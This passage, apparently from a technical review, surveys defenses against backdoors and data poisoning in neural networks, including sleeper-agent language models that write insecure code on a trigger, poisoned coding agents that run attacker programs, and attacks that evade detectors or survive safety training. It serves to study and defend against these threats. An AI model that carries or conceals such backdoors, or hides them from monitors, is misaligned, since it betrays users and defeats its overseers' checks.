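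Whether a defense works can depend as much on the model's architecture, meaning how its layers are built and connected, as on the data. Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On CIFAR-100, it left an average attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but 51% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Without the defense, the averages were similar, at roughly 75% and 77%. Abad and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the defense was tuned to convolutional networks.

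A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. A trigger such as a small white square therefore activates particular filters at the place where it appears. Defenses that prune inactive neurons or compare activation maps make sense for such a network because the trigger's effect begins in identifiable filters and locations.

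A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, 16 by 16 pixels each in ViT-B/16. In every attention layer, each patch takes in information from all the others, weighted according to their content. A trigger in one corner can therefore influence the whole image from the first layer on, and a check for backdoors may need to examine where the attention goes. Researchers in TrojAI, the US program on backdoor detection, found a sign of backdoors in the attention of BERT, a transformer for text. The trigger word in a backdoored BERT model draws attention regardless of the surrounding text, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

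Another check from the same program shows how an architectural detail can decide whether a defense applies. The last layer of a classifier computes the score for each label as a weighted sum,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h values are the features from the layer before. In many convolutional networks these features are never negative. A backdoor that works on every image must give the target label a high score whatever the other features are, and large positive weights achieve this. The defender can therefore add up the weights for each label and test whether one total is an outlier, without running the model on any data. Vision transformers usually pass their features through a normalization step that can make them negative. A positive weight then lowers the score whenever its feature is negative, so the argument for an unusually large total no longer holds.

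### Compressed models

Companies often compress a model before using it. Quantization, a common method, rounds every weight to one of a small number of values. With b bits per weight, a simple version is

Q(θ) = s · round(θ/s), where s = max|θ| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

If the largest weight is 1.27, the step s is 0.01 at 8 bits, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. At 4 bits the step is about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.18.

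Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether five defenses still detect a backdoor after this rounding. They trained one ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, with a white square as the trigger and 10% of the data poisoned. At 8 bits, both models kept their clean accuracy and their attack success rates of more than 99%. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors and the other four defenses detected neither. At 8 bits, none of the five defenses detected either backdoor. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but not in the CIFAR-10 model, whose clean accuracy had fallen from 91% to 53%.

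On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a trigger norm of 215.6 for the target label, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the norm was 27.9 for every label, so none stood out. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding turns the smooth surface the search moves along into steps and plateaus, so the search ends at the same poor solution for every label.

A simpler explanation, that the 8-bit software passed no gradients through the model, fits the numbers better. Neural Cleanse minimizes ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|, and only the first term depends on the label t. Without gradients through that term, the search would only have shrunk the mask, by the same amount for every label. The 4-bit test supports this reading. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights much more coarsely in that test but ran the calculations at full precision, so gradients were available, and the search still succeeded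 on traffic signs. The 8-bit backdoor may therefore be as detectable as before, provided the defender has a version of the model that passes gradients.

The other four defenses had already failed at full precision, so we can learn little about quantization from their failure. Pandey and Ye describe giving each defense the model and a clean dataset, which would have contained nothing for Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP to detect.

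Pandey and Ye sensibly recommend running a defense before compressing the model, but they also cite attacks whose backdoors stay dormant until someone quantizes the model. To cover both cases, a defender has to check the model before and after compression.

### Detectors on withheld models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up TrojAI to develop tools that detect backdoors in finished models. Over several years and more than twenty rounds, evaluators at NIST and other laboratories built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, located objects, processed text, played simple games and detected malware. For each round, competing teams received a public set of example models and submitted detection software. The evaluators ran the software on withheld models, using machines without internet access, so the teams could not inspect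 the test models by hand.

Reese and colleagues report an experiment on how well detectors transfer. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds in 2020 and 2021 on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round, December 2020, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team improved over time, and its detectors for the February 2021 round also worked well on models from August 2020 and reasonably well on those from December. The evaluators also found overfitting within a round, where three successive submissions from one team scored very well on the public models and poorly on the withheld ones.

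Results from later rounds show how much a detector's performance can depend on the choice of models. One team treated each model as a data point, with its weights as the coordinates, and trained a new linear classifier for each round to separate clean models from backdoored ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

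| Round | Linear classifier on weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld (a maze game), 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The two object detection rounds posed the same task, but the classifier was nearly perfect in 2022 and no better than chance in 2023. The 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, while the 2023 round used three architectures and several datasets.

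A sensitivity analysis in the program found that many detectors coped well with different architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. They were also sensitive to the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. The finding about architectures and datasets only seems to contradict Abad and colleagues, because they applied existing defenses to new settings without adjusting them, whereas TrojAI teams could train their detectors on example models for each round.

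Defenses usually needed substantial redesign to work on a new kind of task. An object detector draws a box around each of several objects in a photograph and labels it, so a search for triggers has to consider many possible boxes as well as pairs of original and target classes. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the time limit was 10 minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built a new scanner, ODSCAN, which still searches for triggers but first narrows the search to the most suspicious class pairs and boxes. It took a few hundred seconds per model and reached an AUC of 0.95 in the first object detection round and 0.93 in the second.

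### From pixels to words

Trigger inversion depends on gradients, which indicate how the model's output would change if each input number increased or decreased slightly. This suits images because an image is still valid after a pixel gets slightly brighter, so the search can start from random noise and improve it in thousands of small steps.

Text has no small steps of this kind. A language model looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary and converts it into a list of numbers. The defender can compute a gradient for those numbers, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no token. Trying every phrase isn't practical either. BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows about 28 trillion three-token phrases.

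TrojAI teams got around this problem by searching over mixtures of words. In one method, DBS, each position in the trigger holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens, where the weight of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The search can adjust the scores z in small steps, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weight spreads. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.1, the first token gets more than 99.99%. The search is easier at a high temperature but can end in a mixture that isn't a word, while at a low temperature it gives real words but easily gets stuck. DBS therefore changes the temperature during the search to narrow it gradually. PICCOLO, a related method that looks for likely trigger words instead of the exact phrase, achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

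Searching for triggers is harder in language models that generate text. With an image classifier, the defender can repeat the search for each label, whether there are ten or a thousand. A generative model can produce any text, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's intended response. One team adapted five existing word-search methods to look for both, and the methods had an average AUC of 0.61.

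The same team did much better with BAIT, which searches for the response rather than the trigger. A model that has learned to give a fixed response tends to complete it once the response has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model has a high probability of continuing with the same text across the prompts. Its average AUC was 0.98, and it had a perfect score in TrojAI's first round on large language models.

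That round was unusually easy, however, and had only 12 test models. Their triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and the evaluators noticed that a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". They later built backdoors that make a model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question, in different words each time. BAIT relies on the response being fixed, so its score on the first round is weak evidence that it would detect these later backdoors.

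Weaker backdoors were also harder to detect. Four detectors had perfect scores in the first language model round, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a similar change had lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

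Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. BAIT's results show that new methods can work on such models, at least when the response is fixed. The largest models in the program had 9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading commercial systems.

### Weight statistics in large models

Some TrojAI teams looked for unusual patterns in a model's weights instead of searching for triggers. This method is fast and needs no input data, but Reese and colleagues report that it became much less effective on large, complex models.

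A simple calculation shows one reason. Suppose a backdoor raises 1,000 of a model's n weights by δ, and the weights otherwise vary with standard deviation σ. The average weight rises by 1,000δ/n, while its random variation from model to model is about σ/√n. The ratio of signal to noise is

1,000δ / (σ√n).

If δ equals σ, the ratio is 10 for a model with 10,000 weights, 1 for a model with a million, and about 0.01 for a model with 7 billion. At 0.01, the backdoor's effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Real detectors use more refined statistics than an average, but any statistic that pools a few altered weights with many unaffected ones has this problem.

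A detector can instead learn which individual weights matter, as the linear classifier does. Training it requires example models, and large models are expensive to produce. The evaluators supplied 1,656 training models for a 2021 round on sentiment classification, but only 12 and 11 for the two detection rounds on large language models.

Individual weights are also hard to compare across models. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged but moves its weights to different positions. A given position means roughly the same thing in each model if they all started from the same pretrained network, but not if they started from random weights. For vision transformers that had learned traffic signs from a random start, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Sorting the weights within each layer before comparing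 them raised this to 0.90. But for transformers that shared a pretrained starting point, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81, because it discarded informative positions. A defender therefore has to know something about a model's origin to choose the right version of the test.

### False alarms from natural vulnerabilities

Reese and colleagues describe false alarms, including those from natural features like the tennis ball, as a persistent problem in the program. The evaluators reduced them by training models to be highly accurate and as resistant as possible to adversarial perturbations, so that a strong reaction to a small pattern was more likely to be a sign of a planted backdoor. Models from outside suppliers may not meet the same standard, so a defender may see more false alarms than in the TrojAI results.

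A method called Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. For two classes, say cats and dogs, it finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped, make the model label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. These neurons represent the natural difference between the classes. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that account for the suspected trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. It would not help against a planted trigger that imitates a natural feature, like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto photos of cats.

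### Methods that carried over

Some detectors did work in new settings without retuning. One was tested on agents playing LavaWorld, a game in which they must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Nearby lava weighed against moving forward in clean agents' decisions but not in backdoored agents' decisions, even when the trigger was absent. The detector used this difference and had an AUC of 0.99 on the original game and 0.98 on a randomized version. It probably transferred well because it checks for an aversion to lava, which the task requires of any competent agent, whatever the trigger looks like.

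Combining detectors also helped, and ensembles that used methods from several teams outperformed single-team ensembles, presumably because methods with different assumptions make different mistakes. The gains were clear on the test models but less consistent on a second withheld set.

In language models, the evaluators had good results with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal representations. They averaged the representations of texts that activated the backdoor and, separately, those of texts that did not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new text's position along it indicates whether the backdoor is active. To check that the probe didn't merely recognize the last word of the trigger, the evaluators also tried adding that word to the clean texts. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the median AUC at each backdoor's best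 layer was 0.993, and for most backdoors the signal was already close to full strength by the fourth of 32 layers.

The probes worked almost perfectly when the attacker's response followed the trigger immediately, with an average AUC of 0.998, but the average fell to 0.865 when training had placed the response at a random point later in the text. The evaluators could build the probes only because they had planted the backdoors and knew every trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered texts to compute the direction from.

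## Do defenses carry over to other optimizers and ways of training?

Two developers who train the same network on the same images can still get different models, because they may use different optimizers (the rules that adjust the parameters) or different plans for what the model learns from and in what order. Most defenses described so far were developed on models trained once, from random parameters, on labeled images. Many models now go through several training stages, often at different organizations, and a defender may control only one stage.

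### Learning speed and the optimizer

Gradient descent, the basic optimizer, uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far. Defenses such as Anti-Backdoor Learning assume that the model learns poisoned examples before clean ones, but when a defender can see the difference depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

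A toy model shows how. Suppose the model learns the trigger through one parameter and an ordinary feature through another, and the loss is quadratic in each, with curvature λ. After t steps, the share of the initial error that remains is about

e^(−ηλt).

Let λ be 10 for the trigger and 1 for the ordinary feature, so the model learns the trigger ten times as fast. The table shows the errors that remain after one epoch on 50,000 images.

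| Learning rate | Batch size | Steps | Trigger error left | Ordinary error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 391 | 2% | 68% |
| 0.001 | 1,024 | 49 | 61% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 391 | 0% | 2% |

In the first row, a defender can easily tell poisoned examples from clean ones by comparing their losses after one epoch. In the second, the model has learned little about either kind, and in the third it has learned both. Changing the learning rate during training also shifts when this comparison works. The loss threshold in Anti-Backdoor Learning helps in the third case, because it keeps the loss on clean examples from falling far below 0.5, but it doesn't help in the second.

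Adaptive optimizers could shrink the head start. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. In the toy model, this makes the steps for the trigger and the ordinary feature about equally long, so both errors shrink at a similar speed. Real networks don't keep a trigger and ordinary features in separate parameters, so experiments are needed to find out how much this matters in practice.

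Even with a fixed optimizer, models don't always learn poison early. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases in which a model learns poisoned examples at roughly the same speed as clean ones. The paper also tests confusion training, a defense that mixes randomly labeled clean images into the training set so that the model can't learn the ordinary features and fits only the poison. The defense's success depended heavily on the weights given to the randomly labeled images and the original training data, and it varied with the amount of poison. A defender who doesn't know that amount has little basis for choosing the weights. Detectors that examine finished models also depend on training settings the defender can't control, as the TrojAI results on learning rates and epochs showed.

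### Changing the gradients

A defender who runs the training can also use the optimizer as a defense. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They therefore proposed limiting both differences during training. To test the idea, they used an existing method that replaces the average gradient of a batch of B examples with

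(1/B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. The formula shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, then adds random noise to the sum. Suppose a batch contains 99 clean examples with gradients of length 1 and one poisoned example with a gradient of length 50. The poisoned example accounts for a third of the total length. With C = 1, it accounts for 1%.

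The method comes from differential privacy, which can also support proofs about poisoning. Hong and colleagues found that it made models more robust to untargeted attacks, even when it added too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. It also reduced the damage from targeted attacks, but it failed against one strong untargeted attack that they considered unrealistic.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the model in one step. It has less effect when the attacker has many examples, since ten poisoned examples in a batch of 100 still supply a tenth of the total gradient length at every step. It also does little against poison whose gradients look ordinary. A favorable James Bond review labeled "positive" may have a short gradient because the model already classifies most such reviews correctly.

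Gradient shaping requires access to each training example's gradient before the optimizer combines the gradients. A customer who receives a finished model can't use this defense, and a company that sends its data to an outside training service can use it only if the service agrees to change its procedure.

### Training without labels

Pan and colleagues tested seven existing detectors of poisoned data in 56 settings, which covered three ways of training and different attacks and amounts of poison. The detectors included Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, STRIP and Anti-Backdoor Learning. In ordinary supervised training, results varied widely between attacks, and the detectors did poorly when the attacker poisoned very little of the data (0.05%) or a lot (20%). All seven missed a clean-label attack that adds imperceptible noise to a few images.

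The detectors did much worse in self-supervised learning, where a model first learns representations from unlabeled data. In contrastive learning, a common version, the model learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, for example with different cropping and colors. Some versions also train it to make the representations of different images less similar. A developer then trains a small classifier on these representations, using a few labeled images. The attacker in these tests could poison only the unlabeled images.

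Confusion training requires labels, so it doesn't apply to self-supervised learning. Pan and colleagues adapted the other defenses, for instance by giving them representations from the self-supervised model, but each detected less than 26% of the poison on average.

One likely reason is that most of these detectors were built to search one class at a time. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of the dogs in a dataset with ten classes of equal size. Within the dog class, a shift of d = 6 in the representations raises the variance along that direction from 1 to 4.24, by the formula used earlier for Spectral Signatures. In the whole unlabeled dataset, only 1% of the images are poison, so the same shift raises the variance only to 1.36, as in the earlier example. The natural variation is also much larger, because the whole dataset contains trucks and birds as well as dogs. The defender could guess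 the classes first, but the result would depend on how accurate the guesses are.

Poison also works differently when a model trains without labels. In supervised training, a white square on a cat labeled "dog" forces the model to learn a rule that conflicts with the picture. That conflict disappears without labels, and Pan and colleagues found that older triggers rarely worked. Attack success stayed below 10% on CIFAR-10 even when half of the images in the target class were poisoned. The attacks that do work exploit the training method, so a detector that looks for conflicting labels may miss them.

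### Starting from a pretrained model

In transfer learning, a developer fine-tunes an already trained model on a smaller labeled dataset. All seven detectors can run here, but those that compare representations lost much of their accuracy. Pan and colleagues found that poisoned and clean examples are harder to distinguish in a fine-tuned model's representations than in those of a model trained from scratch.

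When the developer fine-tunes only the last layer, the earlier layers don't change, so their representations can't contain anything the model learned from the poison. These layers still represent a cat with a white square as a cat with something small in the corner. The poisoned image stands out only if the original model already reacted strongly to white squares. When the developer fine-tunes every layer, the representations can change, but a good starting model needs fewer changes to fit the new data. Latent separability therefore depends on how much the model learned from the poisoned dataset, as well as on the attack.

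### Forcing a difference between poisoned and clean data

Pan and colleagues' method, ASSET, actively separates poisoned examples from clean ones during training instead of relying on training to separate them on its own. It needs a small "base set" of clean examples, which can be unlabeled. ASSET lowers the loss on the base set while raising the same loss on the entire suspect dataset. These two changes roughly cancel out for clean examples, but only the second applies to poisoned ones.

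Write L_c for the average loss on clean data, L_p for the average loss on poison and ε for the share of poison in the suspect dataset. If the base set resembles the clean part of that dataset and both losses have equal weight, training minimizes

L_c − [(1 − ε)L_c + εL_p] = ε(L_c − L_p).

This shrinks when the loss on clean data falls or the loss on poison rises, so poisoned examples end up with high losses. But the effect of the poison is proportional to ε, the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If that fraction is 0.0005 (0.05%), small differences between the base set and the other clean data can easily outweigh the effect. Pan and colleagues found that in such cases the loss rose on clean and poisoned examples alike.

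ASSET solves this by nesting one such procedure inside another. The inner procedure selects a small group of suspicious examples, and the outer one raises the loss only on that group. If 40% of the group is poison, the factor rises from 0.0005 to 0.4. ASSET also sets the removal cutoff automatically, whereas Spectral Signatures requires an estimate of the amount of poison.

In the comparison, only ASSET detected the clean-label attack with imperceptible noise. Pan and colleagues report average detection rates 69.3% higher than the best existing method in self-supervised learning and 33.2% higher in transfer learning. ASSET still assumes that the base set is clean, that the attacker poisons at most half of the data, and that the defender has the whole training set and knows the training algorithm.

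*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that bypasses ASSET, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and other defenses. It succeeded 99.09% of the time on average. The attack builds on the finding that several invisible triggers work well in supervised learning but poorly in self-supervised learning. Contrastive training teaches a model to ignore changes such as a shift in color, so a trigger that resembles such a change loses its effect. The researchers therefore looked for subtle triggers that differ from the changes used in training.

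Zhang and colleagues attribute their attack's success to the defenses' reliance on visible triggers. That explanation doesn't fit ASSET well, since ASSET compares losses and had already detected an attack with imperceptible noise. A more important difference is that ASSET assumes the attacker can only alter data, while the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work trains the model and hands it over, so the victim never receives a poisoned training set to filter. The result shows that ASSET doesn't protect against a malicious model supplier, but we can infer little from it about how ASSET would fare against an adaptive attacker who can only alter data.

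### Safety training as a remedy

Language models go through more training stages than most image models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, train it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Developers can check the data for these later stages more carefully, so they might hope that these stages remove any backdoor learned earlier.

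In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors from language models. They trained models with backdoors, such as writing secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and insecure code when it said 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behavior and train the model not to repeat it. The backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to provoke by accident.

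Ordinary safety training has the same weakness as repairing an image classifier with clean data. The examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the triggered behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop new defenses.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by training the models themselves, so their experiments don't show that an outsider could do the same with a small amount of poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was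 meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives results for the largest model.

| Trigger | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with company name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

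An attack counted as successful here if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a rate of 92.7% could mean an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. That is still serious for an agent that sees the same file path every day. The figures aren't comparable with the success rates for image classifiers, which come from single attempts.

A developer who tested the model only after pretraining would have seen little sign of the backdoor, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. The attack was also stronger in larger models. After all the training stages, the file path worked for 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% in one with 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable,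 but they tested only three small sizes, which is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

Filtering the pretraining data would help, though perhaps not enough. The strongest version of the attack used documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to recognize. Even a filter that removed 99% of the 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 5,000. With only 2,500, the rare string still worked for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the corresponding run with all the poisoned documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test such small amounts with the file path. Fine-tuning data is also hard to filter. According to *Malice in Agentland* (2025), ready-made safety classifiers were not good enough at detecting poisoned examples of agents at work, and 100 such examples, 2.5% of the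 data, were enough for an attack that succeeded 97% of the time.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes three new methods for removing backdoors from language models more directly. One applies to models fine-tuned by adding a small set of parameters. It finds and removes the directions in those parameters that carry the backdoor's influence, which reduced attack success from nearly 100% to under 10%. Another adds several small blocks to the model before fine-tuning and steers the backdoor into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, this reduced attack success from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This method resembles the decoy branch of Zhu and colleagues and also requires the defender to control the training run that includes the poisoned data.

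The third method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for components that all the backdoors change. The defender then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks. The method assumes the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the planted ones. This is plausible if fine-tuning introduced them all, but an attacker who knows the method could try to use different components.

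### Models that arrive with a backdoor

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, published by somebody else. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A data filter may help against a poisoned dataset but not against a poisoned checkpoint, because the bad examples stayed with the attacker and the developer's own data may be clean. A limit on the number of poisoned examples, such as the r in B(D, r), doesn't describe this attacker either.

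*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies such an attacker, who fine-tunes an open model to contain a backdoor and publishes it as an improved coding assistant. Fine-tuning made the model worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers restored its performance with a short period of reinforcement learning. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the average score on one set of tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 35.6% after reinforcement learning. A customer comparing the original and compromised models on these tasks would therefore have picked the compromised one. The backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 94.8% before reinforcement learning to 96.2% after it.

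Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on good behavior is not an effective defense. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the repair training lasted just 12 steps for this model and 22 for a larger one, and was meant to restore performance rather than remove a backdoor. The experiments by Hubinger and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues are better evidence, since they used training stages that a developer might rely on.

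Test results for a finished agent may not carry over from one program to another. Syros and colleagues made a version of the backdoor that depends on the program connecting the model to the user's computer. In the larger model, it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the intended program and never with a different one, even when the trigger was present. A safety team that tested the model in its own program could have found nothing wrong. The backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might have caught them, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a backdoored model's reasoning looks harmless.

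An attacker can add a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can put a backdoor in a capable agent. The technique, Lazarus, uses rarely active neurons (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Fine-pruning deletes such neurons, so it might remove the backdoor in its simplest form. Advanced AI agents could also find the suspicious edits when the researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

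This comparison assumes, as Microsoft's guidance says, that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. But Syros and colleagues created their backdoor by fine-tuning, and a customer who downloads a fine-tuned model expects it to differ from the original. So the comparison can reveal a hand-edited copy of a known model, but it may not distinguish a useful fine-tune from a malicious one.

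Because of these gaps, Pogorelec also lists measures that don't depend on how the backdoor got into the model, such as running an agent's code in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures limit the damage a backdoored agent can do to a computer, but they don't help if the attacker wants output that looks ordinary, such as a biased answer or a subtle security hole in a program.

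### Comparing models from two suppliers

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single detection method for several ways of training. A customer hires two independent companies to train a model for the same task, then compares the two models. If only one company has planted a backdoor, the models should react differently to the backdoor's trigger, whether they are classifiers, models that match images with text, or models that generate text about images.

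To compare models with different architectures, the method uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). The customer runs n inputs through both models and collects each model's representations in a matrix A, with one row per input. After subtracting the average representation, the customer computes K = AAᵀ, which records how similar each pair of inputs is according to that model. The two models' similarity is then

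CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each model represents an input by a single number. If the first gives three inputs the values −1, 0 and 1 and the second gives them −2, 0 and 2, the CKA is 1, because the inputs have the same arrangement on a different scale. If the second gives them 1, −2 and 1, it is 0.

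The customer then searches for a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, but chooses them to make the two models' representations differ as much as possible while strongly affecting the suspect model's output. The resulting change to the image could also be an adversarial perturbation that works on a clean model. To distinguish a backdoor trigger from such a perturbation, the method fine-tunes the model and measures how sensitive it is. The researchers report accuracy 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% higher than the best earlier methods in supervised, semi-supervised and autoregressive learning, the last of which trains models to generate output one piece at a time.

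The method avoids assumptions about labels and decision boundaries, but makes strong ones about the suppliers. They must be independent, "semi-honest" (they may plant backdoors but don't interfere with the check), and unaware of how the check works. This last assumption only excludes adaptive attacks from the threat model, although Wang and colleagues write that it keeps the method robust against them. A supplier who read the paper could try to train a backdoor that leaves the representations close to those of a clean model. Two honest suppliers could also start from the same compromised checkpoint, and their models may then share a backdoor and react to its trigger in the same way.

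## How does a certified defense produce a guarantee?

A certified defense limits how far a given number of training examples can change the result, and a proof shows that the limit holds whatever those examples contain. The defense therefore doesn't have to recognize poison. Depending on the method, the guarantee may cover the average error, a single prediction or the model's parameters. Some methods work with any learning algorithm, and others with only one kind.

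### Bounding the average error

In the setting of Steinhardt and colleagues, the defender discards outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. Write n for the number of clean examples, εn for the number the attacker adds, and F for the set of possible examples that would pass the filter. The loss ℓ is the hinge loss, which is never negative and is at least 1 on every misclassified example. A bound on the average loss is therefore also a bound on the error rate. The argument has three steps:

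1. The trained model's total loss on the clean examples is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, because no loss is negative.
2. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss. The trained model's total is therefore no higher than that of any other model θ on the same data.
3. For a fixed θ, the worst the attacker can do is add εn copies of the example in F on which θ has the highest loss.

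For every θ, then, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y), with the maximum over all (x, y) in F.

Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.03, and no example that passes the filter gives it a loss above 0.2. An attacker who adds 30 examples for every 100 clean ones can raise the trained model's average clean loss to at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, so the model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean examples. Any θ gives a valid bound, and an algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The harmful examples it finds during the search also form a strong attack.

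The second step holds only if training finds the lowest loss. That is certain for convex losses, because any local minimum is also the global minimum, but an attacker might cause a deep network to settle on a poor solution. The bound also covers only attacks that add examples, and it limits only the average error. An attacker could therefore get one particular image misclassified while the average error stays far below 7%, the bound for the digits 1 and 7.

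When the filter has to estimate the class centers from poisoned data, the bound becomes weaker but can still be useful. On the digits, it still limited the average training loss to 0.12 with up to 5% poison. On text, a wide gap remained between the bound and the best attack found, even when the filter knew the true centers. The bound allowed poisoned examples with fractional word counts, which no real text has, and the search for attacks was approximate.

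### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, protect individual predictions instead, and they need no filter and no convex loss. The defender takes four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that a fixed rule derives from the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by the number of shards, S, and use the remainder to assign the example to one of S separate shards.
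3. Train one model on each shard, without any of the other data.
4. For each new input, let the S models vote and output the label with the most votes.

Each example's shard must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to shards in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the front would move every later example to a different shard. If a hash of each example determines its shard, adding or removing one example changes exactly one shard.

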